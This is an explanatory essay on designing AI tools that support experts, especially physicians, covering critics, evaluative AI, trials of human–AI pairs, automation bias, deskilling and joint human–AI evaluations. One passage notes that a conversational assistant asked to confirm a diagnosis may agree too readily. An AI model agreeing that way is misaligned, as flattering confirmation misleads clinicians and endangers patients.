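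A recommendation system reads the patient's record and displays "autoimmune hepatitis, 82%". If the developers have calibrated the score properly, about 82 of every 100 patients who receive it have the disease, but this patient may differ from those the developers used. The score also leaves out the harm a mistake could do. Steroids raise blood sugar, and the patient's is already high. Woods warned that many confidence values only rank the options, even though they look like exact measurements on the display. INTERNIST-I's points would mislead physicians this way if a designer converted them into percentages. The physician also learns nothing about why her own view differs from the system's, so she may accept a wrong answer or dismiss a right one.

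With a critic, the physician has to commit to a plan first, which here is to treat the bile-duct disease without taking a liver sample. The program compares the plan with its own analysis and comments on the differences. It notes that the bile-duct disease does not easily explain the patient's high level of the antibody IgG or her positive result on a blood test associated with lupus, and it suggests further antibody tests before treatment. The physician then has to revise the plan or defend it. If a critic comments on trivial things, doctors learn to dismiss its comments. They may also take an absence of comments as approval when the program lacks the relevant knowledge.

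Several teams first tried systems that were closer to telling experts what to do, then turned to critics, which comment on experts' own decisions. *CLiFF Notes*, a collection of research summaries from the University of Pennsylvania, describes TraumAID, a program for treating injured patients. Its developers first wanted it to tell physicians which procedures to carry out. After testing an early version in an emergency room, they made it check physicians' orders instead and comment only when the orders departed too far from its standards.

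In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a third design, "evaluative AI". He argues that recommendations, even with explanations, take control away from the person and do not suit how people decide, which is by comparing hypotheses. Evaluative AI gives evidence for and against each hypothesis the person wants to consider and does not have to recommend one. For this patient, it might display the following.

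| | Autoimmune hepatitis | Primary biliary cholangitis |
|---|---|---|
| For | High IgG; positive lupus-related test; high level of a liver enzyme, SGOT | High level of a bile-duct enzyme, alkaline phosphatase; high IgM |
| Against | Bile-duct enzyme higher than usual for this disease | No fatty deposits in the skin |
| Still unknown | Liver biopsy | Cholesterol; antimitochondrial antibodies |

A program can calculate how much each finding counts:

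weight of evidence = log(probability of the finding if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the finding if it is false)

If, to use invented figures, 80% of patients with autoimmune hepatitis had high IgG and 20% of the other patients under consideration did, high IgG would have a weight of log 4, or about 1.4, in favour of autoimmune hepatitis. A negative weight counts against the hypothesis.

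The physician has to choose the hypotheses, weigh the findings and decide. That takes time, and the right answer may not be among the hypotheses she chose, since some patients have both diseases at once. Related findings can also make the evidence for a diagnosis look stronger than it is. INTERNIST-I, for example, counted raised bilirubin in the blood and bilirubin in the urine separately, although one usually accompanies the other. In the 1980s, QMR could already list the findings for and against a diagnosis. Tim Miller's more original claim is that such a list should often replace a recommendation.

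A conversational assistant, the fourth design, can be used in any of these ways. The physician pastes in her notes and may ask for a diagnosis, criticism of her plan or the evidence on each side. She therefore has to choose a good question, include the relevant facts and check the reply. If she leaves out the IgG result, she may get a fluent answer that doesn't account for it. If she asks the assistant to confirm the bile-duct disease, it may agree too readily.

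Some doctors set the order of these conversations themselves. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), an interview study, trainee family doctors in Germany typically said they formed their own ideas about a diagnosis before using a language model to check them. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." The trainees were describing what they intend to do, and they may act differently at the end of a long shift.

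Developers can also return to rules and combine them with a language model. *Expertise Is What We Want* (Al-Dajani, Duchicela et al., 2025) describes such a system, built at the company Color Health to plan the tests that newly diagnosed cancer patients need. The language model helps turn guidelines into explicit logic and extracts facts from untidy medical records. The company reports more than 95% accuracy. As with MYCIN, developers can test and update individual pieces of the logic, which is much harder to do inside a language model.

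### Spreadsheets, translations and patents

Outside medicine, the best-known argument for this approach is *Agency plus automation* (2019), by Jeffrey Heer, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. It describes tools for cleaning data, exploring it with charts, and translating text. Suppose a spreadsheet has rows such as "Reported crime in Alabama" and an analyst wants a separate column of states. She highlights "Alabama". The program suggests several rules that would produce this selection, such as taking the text after "in", and previews what each would do to the table. She picks or edits one, and the program adds it to a list of steps that she can inspect, change and run again.

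Heer stresses that the person and the program work on the same list of steps. The analyst can therefore find a faulty step and repair it, whereas with an oracle she could only accept or reject the finished table. She still has to check rows beyond the preview, because a rule that works on the first twenty may fail on a later one that contains "in" twice.

Nirenburg (2017), in *Cognitive Systems*, uses "prosthesis" for a system that tries to supplant people and "orthosis" for one that works alongside them. Google Translate is a prosthesis in his sense, even if a person corrects the result afterwards. An orthosis would translate what it could and guide the translator through the difficult passages. It might explain that a comparison with Charles Ryder and Sebastian Flyte refers to Evelyn Waugh's novel *Brideshead Revisited*. Nirenburg argues that such a system would have to understand language,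 people's motives and some of their beliefs at a human level. If he is right, developers must achieve much of the emulation goal before they can build the best tools for empowerment.

Nirenburg's argument is too strong for simpler tools. As a translator typed, Heer's system suggested how the sentence might continue, using statistical methods that came nowhere near human understanding. In a 2014 study by Heer and colleagues, professional translators worked faster when they followed the usual practice of correcting a finished machine translation, but they produced better translations with the interactive system. The argument fits more ambitious tools better. Language models can now explain the allusion to Waugh because their developers trained them to imitate human writing.

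Patent examiners have a tool that needs less understanding. They must check whether anyone has already described an applicant's invention, and with older search methods they might spend a whole day searching thousands of documents. In 2021 the US patent office began adding AI to its search software. With a feature called More Like This, an examiner selects a relevant document and the program finds others with related ideas, even if they use different words. The examiner can give more weight to the new part of an invention and less to the industry's stock phrases. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the tool returns results in seconds, while the previous one took hours.

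By June 2024, almost 80% of examiners had used at least one of the patent office's AI search features. This shows that they were willing to try the features, but it doesn't measure whether the office now grants better patents. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively call the tool pro-worker because it could leave examiners more time for judgment and for deeper comparisons that were not feasible before. They add that if examiners simply do the same work faster, the tool may only save labour. The design leaves examiners in charge of the search, but the patent office decides how to use the time saved.

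### What happens when researchers compare designs

Most studies compare physicians with and without an AI system, so they cannot show whether another design would have worked better. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (2026), 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases alone, then reassessed them later the same day with a language model's main diagnosis and five alternatives. Because the physicians saw each case twice, the second look could explain part of any improvement.

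A few experiments have tested whether a program's advice should come before or after the physician forms an opinion. Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*, studied a program that supports family doctors' first impressions, because the first diagnoses that come to mind strongly affect the final one. An earlier trial by Kostopoulou's group, with 297 family doctors, compared giving a list of possible diagnoses at the start of a case with giving it after the doctors had gathered their information. The early list raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by about 31%, while the late list had no clear effect. This is some evidence against the timing of critiquing programs, which wait until the physician has a plan.

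A 2025 trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, found a smaller difference. Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians diagnostic cases and a chatbot that compared its assessment with theirs, commenting on where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the chatbot's opinion first scored 85% on average, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with conventional reference sources scored 75%. Because the chatbot discussed disagreements, clinicians who saw its opinion second may have found it harder to ignore than a bare list.

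Physicians who rely on a recommendation do worse when it is wrong. In another randomized trial from 2025, Qazi and colleagues gave six cases with advice from a language model to 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other group. The physicians could reject the advice, but many did not notice the errors, as Woods had feared.

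There is some evidence that other designs reduce this reliance. When Tim Miller and colleagues tested evaluative AI in 2024, people made more accurate decisions with it than with recommendations and relied on the machine less, though they ignored good evidence slightly more often. A small 2025 study by Reicherts and colleagues compared a recommender with a program that commented on people's reasoning about investments. The commenting program fitted better into their thinking and led to slightly better results, but the recommender took less effort to use and gave more new ideas. Neither study tested physicians, who have more knowledge and usually less time.

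Many aids have been adopted or abandoned because of how long they took to use, and newer ones take far less time than INTERNIST-I did. *Diagnostic omission errors in acute paediatric practice* (2006) tested a system in which junior doctors described a sick child in their own words, entered their own plan and then saw up to ten suggested diagnoses. They typically spent under two minutes on it. Specialists judged 45% of the original plans unsafe and 33% of the revised ones. But the doctors sought the system's help in only about 9% of their assessments, partly because they had to decide when they needed it.

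A critic that runs in the background removes that decision. In 2025, the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health and OpenAI reported on AI Consult, which checks a clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who did not, but patients' reports of recovery did not clearly differ between the two groups. OpenAI supplied the model and helped run the study. As with QMR, the benefit also depended on coaching staff to use the tool. As the study went on, the clinicians' notes set off fewer red signals on the first check, which suggests that they had begun to avoid some of these mistakes before the program flagged them.

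## Do experts with AI do better than AI alone?

The Kenyan clinicians who had AI Consult made fewer errors than those without it, but the study did not test the AI without a clinician. Most studies of decision support leave out that comparison, which matters for any design that gives an expert the final decision. One objection to such designs is that if the AI is more accurate than the expert, the expert's changes will make its answers worse on balance, and patients or clients will be harmed by the extra mistakes.

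### How an 80% expert can improve a 90% system

Suppose an AI system gets 90 of 100 cases right and an expert working alone gets 80 right (all figures are invented). Suppose also that the expert is equally accurate on the cases the system gets right and the cases it gets wrong. Working alone, the expert would then get wrong 18 of the 90 cases the system gets right, and get right 8 of the 10 cases it gets wrong. Their joint result depends on what the expert does when the two disagree.

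| What the expert does in a disagreement | Good answers spoiled | Mistakes corrected | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Never follows the system | 18 | 8 | 80 |
| Follows it half the time, at random | 9 | 4 | 85 |
| Can usually tell who is right | 3 | 6 | 93 |
| Can always tell who is right | 0 | 8 | 98 |

The expert who follows the system half the time illustrates the objection. The tool helps that expert, who goes from 80 to 85 correct answers per hundred patients, but the system alone would get 90 right. An expert who can usually tell which of them is right achieves complementarity, meaning that the pair does better than either alone, even though the expert is less accurate than the system.

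The general rule needs three quantities. Let s be the system's accuracy, g the share of its good answers that the expert replaces with wrong ones, and b the share of its bad answers that the expert replaces with right ones. Then

accuracy of the pair = s × (1 − g) + (1 − s) × b

and the pair beats the system when

b ÷ g > s ÷ (1 − s)

For a system that is right 90% of the time, the right-hand side is 9. To improve on the system, the expert must be more than nine times as likely to fix a bad answer as to spoil a good one, because there are nine times as many good answers. The physician in the earlier example fixed half of the bad answers and spoiled a tenth of the good ones, a ratio of only 5.

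The required ratio is 4 for a system with 80% accuracy, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. An expert whose judgement stays the same will therefore improve the results of a mediocre system and worsen those of a very good one. The expert also contributes less if both tend to fail on the same cases. If the expert could solve only 3 of the system's 10 mistakes, the pair would get at most 93 of 100 cases right, even with perfect judgement about which answer to trust.

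### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Because the experiments scored performance in different ways, the researchers converted each result into Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score with AI − average score in the comparison) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

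with a small correction for small samples. They compared the pairs with whichever had done better alone, the people or the AI. On average the pairs scored 0.23 standard deviations lower. Compared with people alone, they scored 0.64 higher. The typical pair thus resembled the expert who goes from 80 to 85 with a system that could have reached 90.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The pairs beat both by 0.46 when people were better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, which used the same design and an equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the pairs 69%. In identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the pairs 90%.

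Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. A second reason follows from the arithmetic above. With an AI that is 73% accurate, people need a ratio of 2.7 to break even. If their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, people who ignore its advice entirely have a ratio of 81 ÷ 19, or about 4.3, for birds but only 55 ÷ 45, or about 1.2, for hotel reviews. To reach 2.7, the people who judged reviews would have needed to choose much more carefully when to disagree with the AI.

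Pairs showed a loss in tasks where people chose between fixed options (−0.27) and a gain in tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The gain could be due to chance, as it rests on only 34 of the 370 results, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so the average mostly describes that arrangement. Only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance.

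Many of the participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. A reanalysis of the same studies, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that human–AI pairs did somewhat better when researchers told participants whether their answers had been right. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants got this feedback and worse results when they did not. One possible reason is that people need to see explanations fail a few times before they can recognise a bad one. But the reanalysis compared separate experiments, which may have differed in other ways.

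A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), used AI agents to find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. It covers only generative AI, such as language models, whereas the earlier one covered mostly older kinds of AI.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Pairs compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Pairs compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
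| Results that included AI alone | 370 | 171 of 1,955 |

The two estimates of the loss are close enough that the difference could be chance, so pairs may not have become worse, but more fluent and versatile AI has not solved the problem. The newer analysis also found better results, against both baselines, where people and AI handled different parts of the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments, because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Since they included only peer-reviewed studies, many of the results must come from models weaker than those people use now.

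### Microsoft's test on difficult diagnoses

The gap between expert and machine was much wider in a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, got 83% of very hard cases right, while generalist physicians with reference materials got 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that physicians without reference materials got 22% of the hard cases right. The hard set contained 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the emergency set 325 hospital records, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026).

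*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in an earlier version of the study. The physician or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions and orders tests, then gives a final diagnosis. A language model with the full case file acts as gatekeeper and releases a finding only when asked for it. If the file lacks a test result, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, so that a missing result doesn't reveal that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model scores the diagnosis on a five-point scale. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

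MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Without MAI-DxO, OpenAI's o3 model focused on the side effects of antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. With MAI-DxO, the same model asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

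The simulation favoured the AI in several ways. Every hard case involved a serious illness, so the researchers could not measure how often the system would find disease in a healthy person. The emergency records covered only patients admitted to hospital, not those sent home. The physicians were generalists who worked alone, often on cases they would have referred to a specialist, and they could not see or touch the patient. The simulation's gatekeeper also answered every question in tidy clinical language, which few patients do. Dominic King, who runs health work at Microsoft AI and whose team produced the simulation, criticised older multiple-choice tests for a similar flaw: "No patient ever came to see me with a nice summary," he told Lapid (2026), in *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*.

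Microsoft compared the system with physicians who did not have it, so the study does not show how well physicians would do with its help. The arithmetic suggests that they would struggle to improve on its answers in such cases. A system with 83% accuracy requires a ratio of 4.9. A physician who gets 36% right and ignores the advice would have a ratio of about 0.6, again assuming unrelated mistakes. To improve on the system, such a physician would have to be extremely good at recognising its errors despite being poor at diagnosing these cases.

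Microsoft's next study of MAI-DxO would test it with real patients but may not pair it with physicians either. Microsoft plans to have patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston talk to the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent ones. EconoTimes reports no start date.

Another team at Beth Israel and Harvard Medical School has already tested an OpenAI model on records of real emergency patients, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). When staff first assessed a patient, the model named the right diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% for the better of two experienced physicians. The model and the physicians worked from text alone and, again, separately. These results make it harder to dismiss Microsoft's figures as a product of its simulation, though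 the gap between the model and the physicians was much narrower than in Microsoft's study.

### Physicians who had the model and did not use its answer

A randomized trial published in 2024 compared physicians using GPT-4, physicians without it, and GPT-4 alone. Ethan Goh and colleagues gave written cases to 50 physicians, half of whom could use the model. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that physicians with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%.

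Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, found a partial explanation in the chat logs. Most physicians had used the model like a search engine, asking it narrow questions, and only a few had pasted in the whole case. The pairs therefore scored low both because physicians were unfamiliar with the software and because they rejected good advice. The result is still evidence against the assumption that giving experts an accurate system makes them accurate.

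Experts working with AI have done better in later trials. In 2025 Goh and colleagues reported on 92 physicians who had to decide how to manage patients, for example whether to start a treatment or wait. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, and about the same as the model alone. Clinicians also did better with the chatbot described earlier, which discussed its disagreements with them. Design and practice can therefore close much of the gap between experts with AI and AI alone that appeared in the first trial. But complementarity requires the pair to beat the AI, and in none of these trials did clinicians with AI clearly outperform the AI alone.

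### Screening trials with real patients

The largest randomized trial in this field tested using AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), about 106,000 Swedish women had either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

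| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that emerged before the next screening, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The study was designed to test whether cancers emerging between screenings would become much more common with AI, and they did not. These cancers became slightly less common, but that could be due to chance.

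The benefit to the women is unclear. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 emerged before the next round. Some of the other additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of harmless tumours.

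MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists with AI do at least as well as two radiologists, with far less work. It cannot show that they do better than the AI alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. An earlier Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to making that comparison. Karin Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI system independently read the mammograms of 55,581 women, and the radiologists could not see the AI's result. Readings by the AI alone would have led to 246 detected cancers, by two radiologists to 250, by one radiologist and the AI to 261, and by all three to 269.

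People and the AI seem to complement each other here, finding partly different cancers. Some of the gain is automatic, however, because an extra reader can only add to the mammograms flagged as suspicious. Radiologists also met to discuss the flagged mammograms before recalling anyone, so none of the four figures is for an AI working entirely without people.

An AI system's advantage over experts may also be smaller than its headline score suggests. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on about 116,000 old mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The system found 54% of the cancers that appeared over the next 39 months, while the first radiologist had found 44%. But its specificity was slightly lower, equivalent to about nine more false alarms per 1,000 women without cancer. Whether the extra detections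 justify the extra false alarms depends on how much harm a false alarm does, which the accuracy figures don't measure.

### Following advice that is wrong

Experts who are less accurate than an AI system can make up for it only if they notice the system's mistakes. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

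In this experiment, the very experienced radiologists corrected 46% of bad suggestions and spoiled 18% of good ones, a ratio of about 2.6. At those rates, they would improve a system that is right less than 72% of the time and make a more accurate one worse. The inexperienced radiologists had a ratio of about 1, so they would improve only a system that was wrong more often than right. The experiment was small, and radiologists often disagree about these categories, so the exact thresholds are unreliable. But even the very experienced radiologists were far below the ratio of 9 needed to improve a system that is right 90% of the time.

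Training does not reliably solve this. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI, and planted errors still misled them. Telling experts to be sceptical can also backfire, since a general suspicion of the system raises g along with b. Experts need to know which kinds of case the system gets wrong, and to learn that they need feedback, which in many fields comes late or never. A radiologist who wrongly clears a mammogram, for example, may not hear about it for two years.

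### Losing the skill to disagree

The arithmetic so far assumes that the expert's skill doesn't change. If using the system erodes that skill, a pair that starts out better than the system alone can end up worse. Suppose the expert who could usually tell who was right loses some skill, and now corrects four mistakes and spoils five good answers. The pair's score falls from 93 to 89, just below that of the system alone.

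The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI helps by highlighting suspicious spots on the screen. Sánchez describes a randomized trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 55% of patients with AI and 40% without it, although most of the extra adenomas were small.

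In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after getting used to it. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done in the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 earlier procedures and 22.4% of the 648 later ones. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall.

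The study did not assign patients or doctors at random, however, so other changes may have affected the result. The doctors may have used AI for the patients who seemed most likely to have adenomas, or the later patients may have been healthier. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the colonoscopies they did with AI, a lower rate than they had without AI in the earlier period. Since trials show that AI raises detection, something besides lost skill probably lowered the later figures. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose so much skill. The result is a good reason to run a randomized trial, but it does not yet establish how much skill doctors lose.

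Experiments on learners are better controlled. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) studied nearly a thousand secondary school students practising mathematics in Turkey. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without one, but 17% lower in a later exam taken without AI. Another group used a version that gave hints prepared with teachers and held back the answers. They did even better in practice, and in the exam they did about as well as students who had practised without AI.

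In Anthropic research published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect among 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant were not clearly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterward, compared with 67% for those without one. Programmers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better than those who had it write the code.

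Both experiments lasted hours or weeks, and neither involved experts who could lose existing skills. Their results are more worrying for the next generation of experts than for the present one. A radiologist trained before AI can check its answer against their own reading of the scan, but one who has always worked with AI's marks on the screen may never learn to form an independent opinion. The results with hints in the Turkish experiment suggest that schools and hospitals could prevent this by having learners attempt a case before they see the answer, though the work would take longer.

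### Reasons to keep an expert involved

Those who want an expert in charge have arguments that don't require the expert to be more accurate than the AI. One is that counting right answers gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose the 90% system makes two mistakes in every hundred cases that would kill the patient. If an expert catches both but turns five right answers into harmless errors, the pair gets only 87 cases right, yet most patients would prefer the pair. But experts also make fatal mistakes, so a hospital would have to show that its doctors catch the system's worst errors without introducing equally bad ones.

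Some decisions can't be scored as right or wrong. Suppose an operation may lengthen an elderly man's life but will keep him in hospital for months. Whether he should have it depends on what he wants from the time he has left. An AI system could ask him that and explain the odds as well as a surgeon could, but the decision would still be his. The case for human control here rests on the patient's authority, which nobody else gains by diagnosing accurately.

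Experts also do much that tests of diagnostic accuracy do not measure, such as examining the patient, noticing inconsistencies in the patient's account, steering the camera and persuading a frightened person to come back. Colonoscopy studies cannot compare a doctor using AI with AI alone, because the software cannot handle the instrument. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their 2024 analysis left out tasks like this, which only a person and a machine together can do. Such work is a better argument for employing doctors than for letting them overrule a more accurate diagnosis. Jessie Gommers, the lead author of MASAI's final paper, has argued in AJMC that AI could free radiologists for other clinical work and so shorten patients' waiting times.

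The legal requirement for a responsible person also does not settle who should make each decision. A hospital is already responsible for the machines that analyse its blood samples, though no doctor repeats the analysis by hand. It could take responsibility for a diagnostic system in the same way, by choosing it carefully and checking its results. If a doctor has to sign every output but has no time to study it, the signature gives the hospital someone to blame without making the patient safer.

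In practice, nobody may know in advance whether the AI is better. The experiments measured people and AI separately and compared the pair with whichever did better, but a hospital that buys a new system has no such measurements for its own patients. Sánchez cites a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when independent researchers tested it. Given one patient who developed sepsis and one who did not, the model gave the higher risk score to the one who developed it only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Doctors who followed the model because of its maker's claims would have served their patients badly.

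But individual doctors are unlikely to notice such a failure, because each sees only a few dozen cases and a model that has become slightly worse still looks right most of the time. To detect the problem, someone has to compare thousands of predictions with patients' outcomes. The risk of hidden failure is therefore a strong argument for human oversight of the whole system, but a weak one for giving a doctor the final say on each answer.

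### Dividing the cases

The objection assumes that the expert and the system both work on every case, but they can divide the cases between them. Suppose the 90% system can flag the cases it is more likely to get wrong (these figures are again invented). Out of 100 cases, it flags 20 and gets 12 of them right, and it gets 78 of the other 80 right. If the hospital accepts the system's answers on those 80 and sends the flagged cases to an expert who gets 16 of them right, the total is 94. The expert is less accurate than the system overall but more accurate on the flagged cases, and can't overturn the system's 78 correct answers because the expert doesn't review them.

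The gain depends on the system's confidence reflecting its accuracy, and on the expert doing better than the system on the cases it hands over. The expert may not do better, because cases that are hard for the system may be hard for people too. If the expert gets only 10 of the 20 right, the total falls to 88, and the hospital would do better to accept all the system's answers.

MASAI used a milder version of this idea, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram and the risk scores determined only how many radiologists did. Screening for diabetic eye disease has gone further. In a trial with 900 people, a system detected 87% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared 91% of those who did not, without a specialist checking its results. A clinic can use such a system to decide which patients need to see an eye doctor, including where no eye doctor would otherwise have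 examined them. This leaves patients better off than if they had to wait for an expert to make every decision.

Dividing cases between experts and the system changes what experts do and may weaken their skills over time. An ophthalmologist who sees only referred patients no longer sees healthy eyes regularly and loses some sense of what is normal. As Bainbridge warned about plant operators, someone who gets only the difficult cases needs more skill but has fewer chances to practise. A hospital could also send experts a random sample of the cases the system is confident about, without showing them its answer. This would keep the experts in practice and let the hospital measure how often they and the system are right.

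People also exercise control by setting the threshold that decides who handles a case, rather than by judging each answer. A low threshold saves money and leaves more patients to the machine, so managers and doctors may want different ones. The threshold also has to be checked regularly. When the British study's team tried Google's mammography system at 12 sites, the team had to reset the threshold because the images differed too much from the older ones.

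## How can empowerment be measured and trained for?

A hospital that wants to divide cases between its doctors and an AI system needs to know how well the doctors do with it. Developers rarely publish that figure. They usually report how well a model does by itself on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) calls this habit the "Replacement Paradigm". Researchers treat a problem as solved once a machine beats people at it without help, so they build machines that need no help.

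Tests with one right answer per question give no credit for much of what makes a good assistant, such as asking what the user meant, admitting uncertainty or teaching the user something. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, who found that a more accurate model can be a worse partner if people cannot predict when it will fail. Kulveit's group also points out that safety researchers already test people and models together. The question of whether a model could help design a bioweapon, for instance, is about what a person could do with it.

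It is hard to say how far benchmarks push companies towards replacing people, because employers would want to save on wages whatever tests researchers used. A stronger complaint is that buyers who want a model that helps staff cannot tell from benchmark scores which one does. A policy article in *Science* made a similar case in August 2026. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing test* (2026), an announcement from a Cambridge research centre, the article proposes judging AI partly by its partnership with people, and no longer by whether it can imitate, match or replace them.

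### Scoring the person and the system together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose a replacement called a centaur evaluation, a test that scores a person and an AI system working together. Brynjolfsson had asked for new benchmarks when he described the Turing Trap, and this is his answer. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, explains the design. Whoever sets the test decides who takes part and with what training, what the person and the model can each see and do, and how to score the result. The score depends on two budgets:

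Y = f(K, L)

The pair's performance is Y = f(K, L), where K is the amount of computing the model may use and L is the minutes of human time. Researchers give the test to the person alone, f(0, L); the AI alone, f(K, 0); and the two together, f(K, L). They can also report how much the score rises with one more minute of human time or a little more computing.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab suggests three ways of finding participants. Researchers can hire crowd workers and give them all the same interface and time limit. A company can assign different models to its own users and compare the outcomes. Or a competition can let entrants bring their own participants, with transcripts published so that others can learn from them.

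The page concedes that human studies are slow, expensive and harder to repeat than automated tests, and that many machine-learning teams have little experience in designing them. Part of its answer is to open existing benchmarks to people, which costs less than inventing new tasks. Differences between participants matter less when many people do the same task with each model, as Haupt and Brynjolfsson propose. But "many" can be a large number. A common rule of thumb is

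people needed per model ≈ 16 × (spread of people's scores ÷ difference to detect)²

If scores typically vary by 20 points from person to person and one model is 5 points better than another (invented figures), a reliable comparison needs about 256 people for each model. Having each person try both models would reduce the number, but a laboratory that tests a new version every few days still could not run such a study each time.

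Kulveit and colleagues want three tiers of testing. Developers would screen every version of a model on its own, use simulated people to try out designs, and save real participants for systems close to release. They warn that simulated people probably show too little of the bias, tiredness and variety of real ones. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) likewise observe in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when such simulations support conclusions about people. Testing with real participants is difficult too, because some are much better than others at working with AI. Unless researchers measure that skill, a good score may reflect the people they happened to recruit.

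The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes its own centaur evaluations as still in preparation, so the project has no results yet.

### When the system does all the work

A high joint score does not show that the person contributed anything. The table compares two imaginary systems on the same task.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 50 | 85 | 86 |
| System B | 50 | 40 | 80 |

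System A has the higher joint score and raises the person's score by more, 36 points against 30. But the person adds only one point to System A's solo score, compared with 40 points to System B's. If centaur evaluations ranked systems by joint score, System A would come first. Its developers could raise its score further by making the person unnecessary, so the evaluations would reward what Haupt and Brynjolfsson want to discourage.

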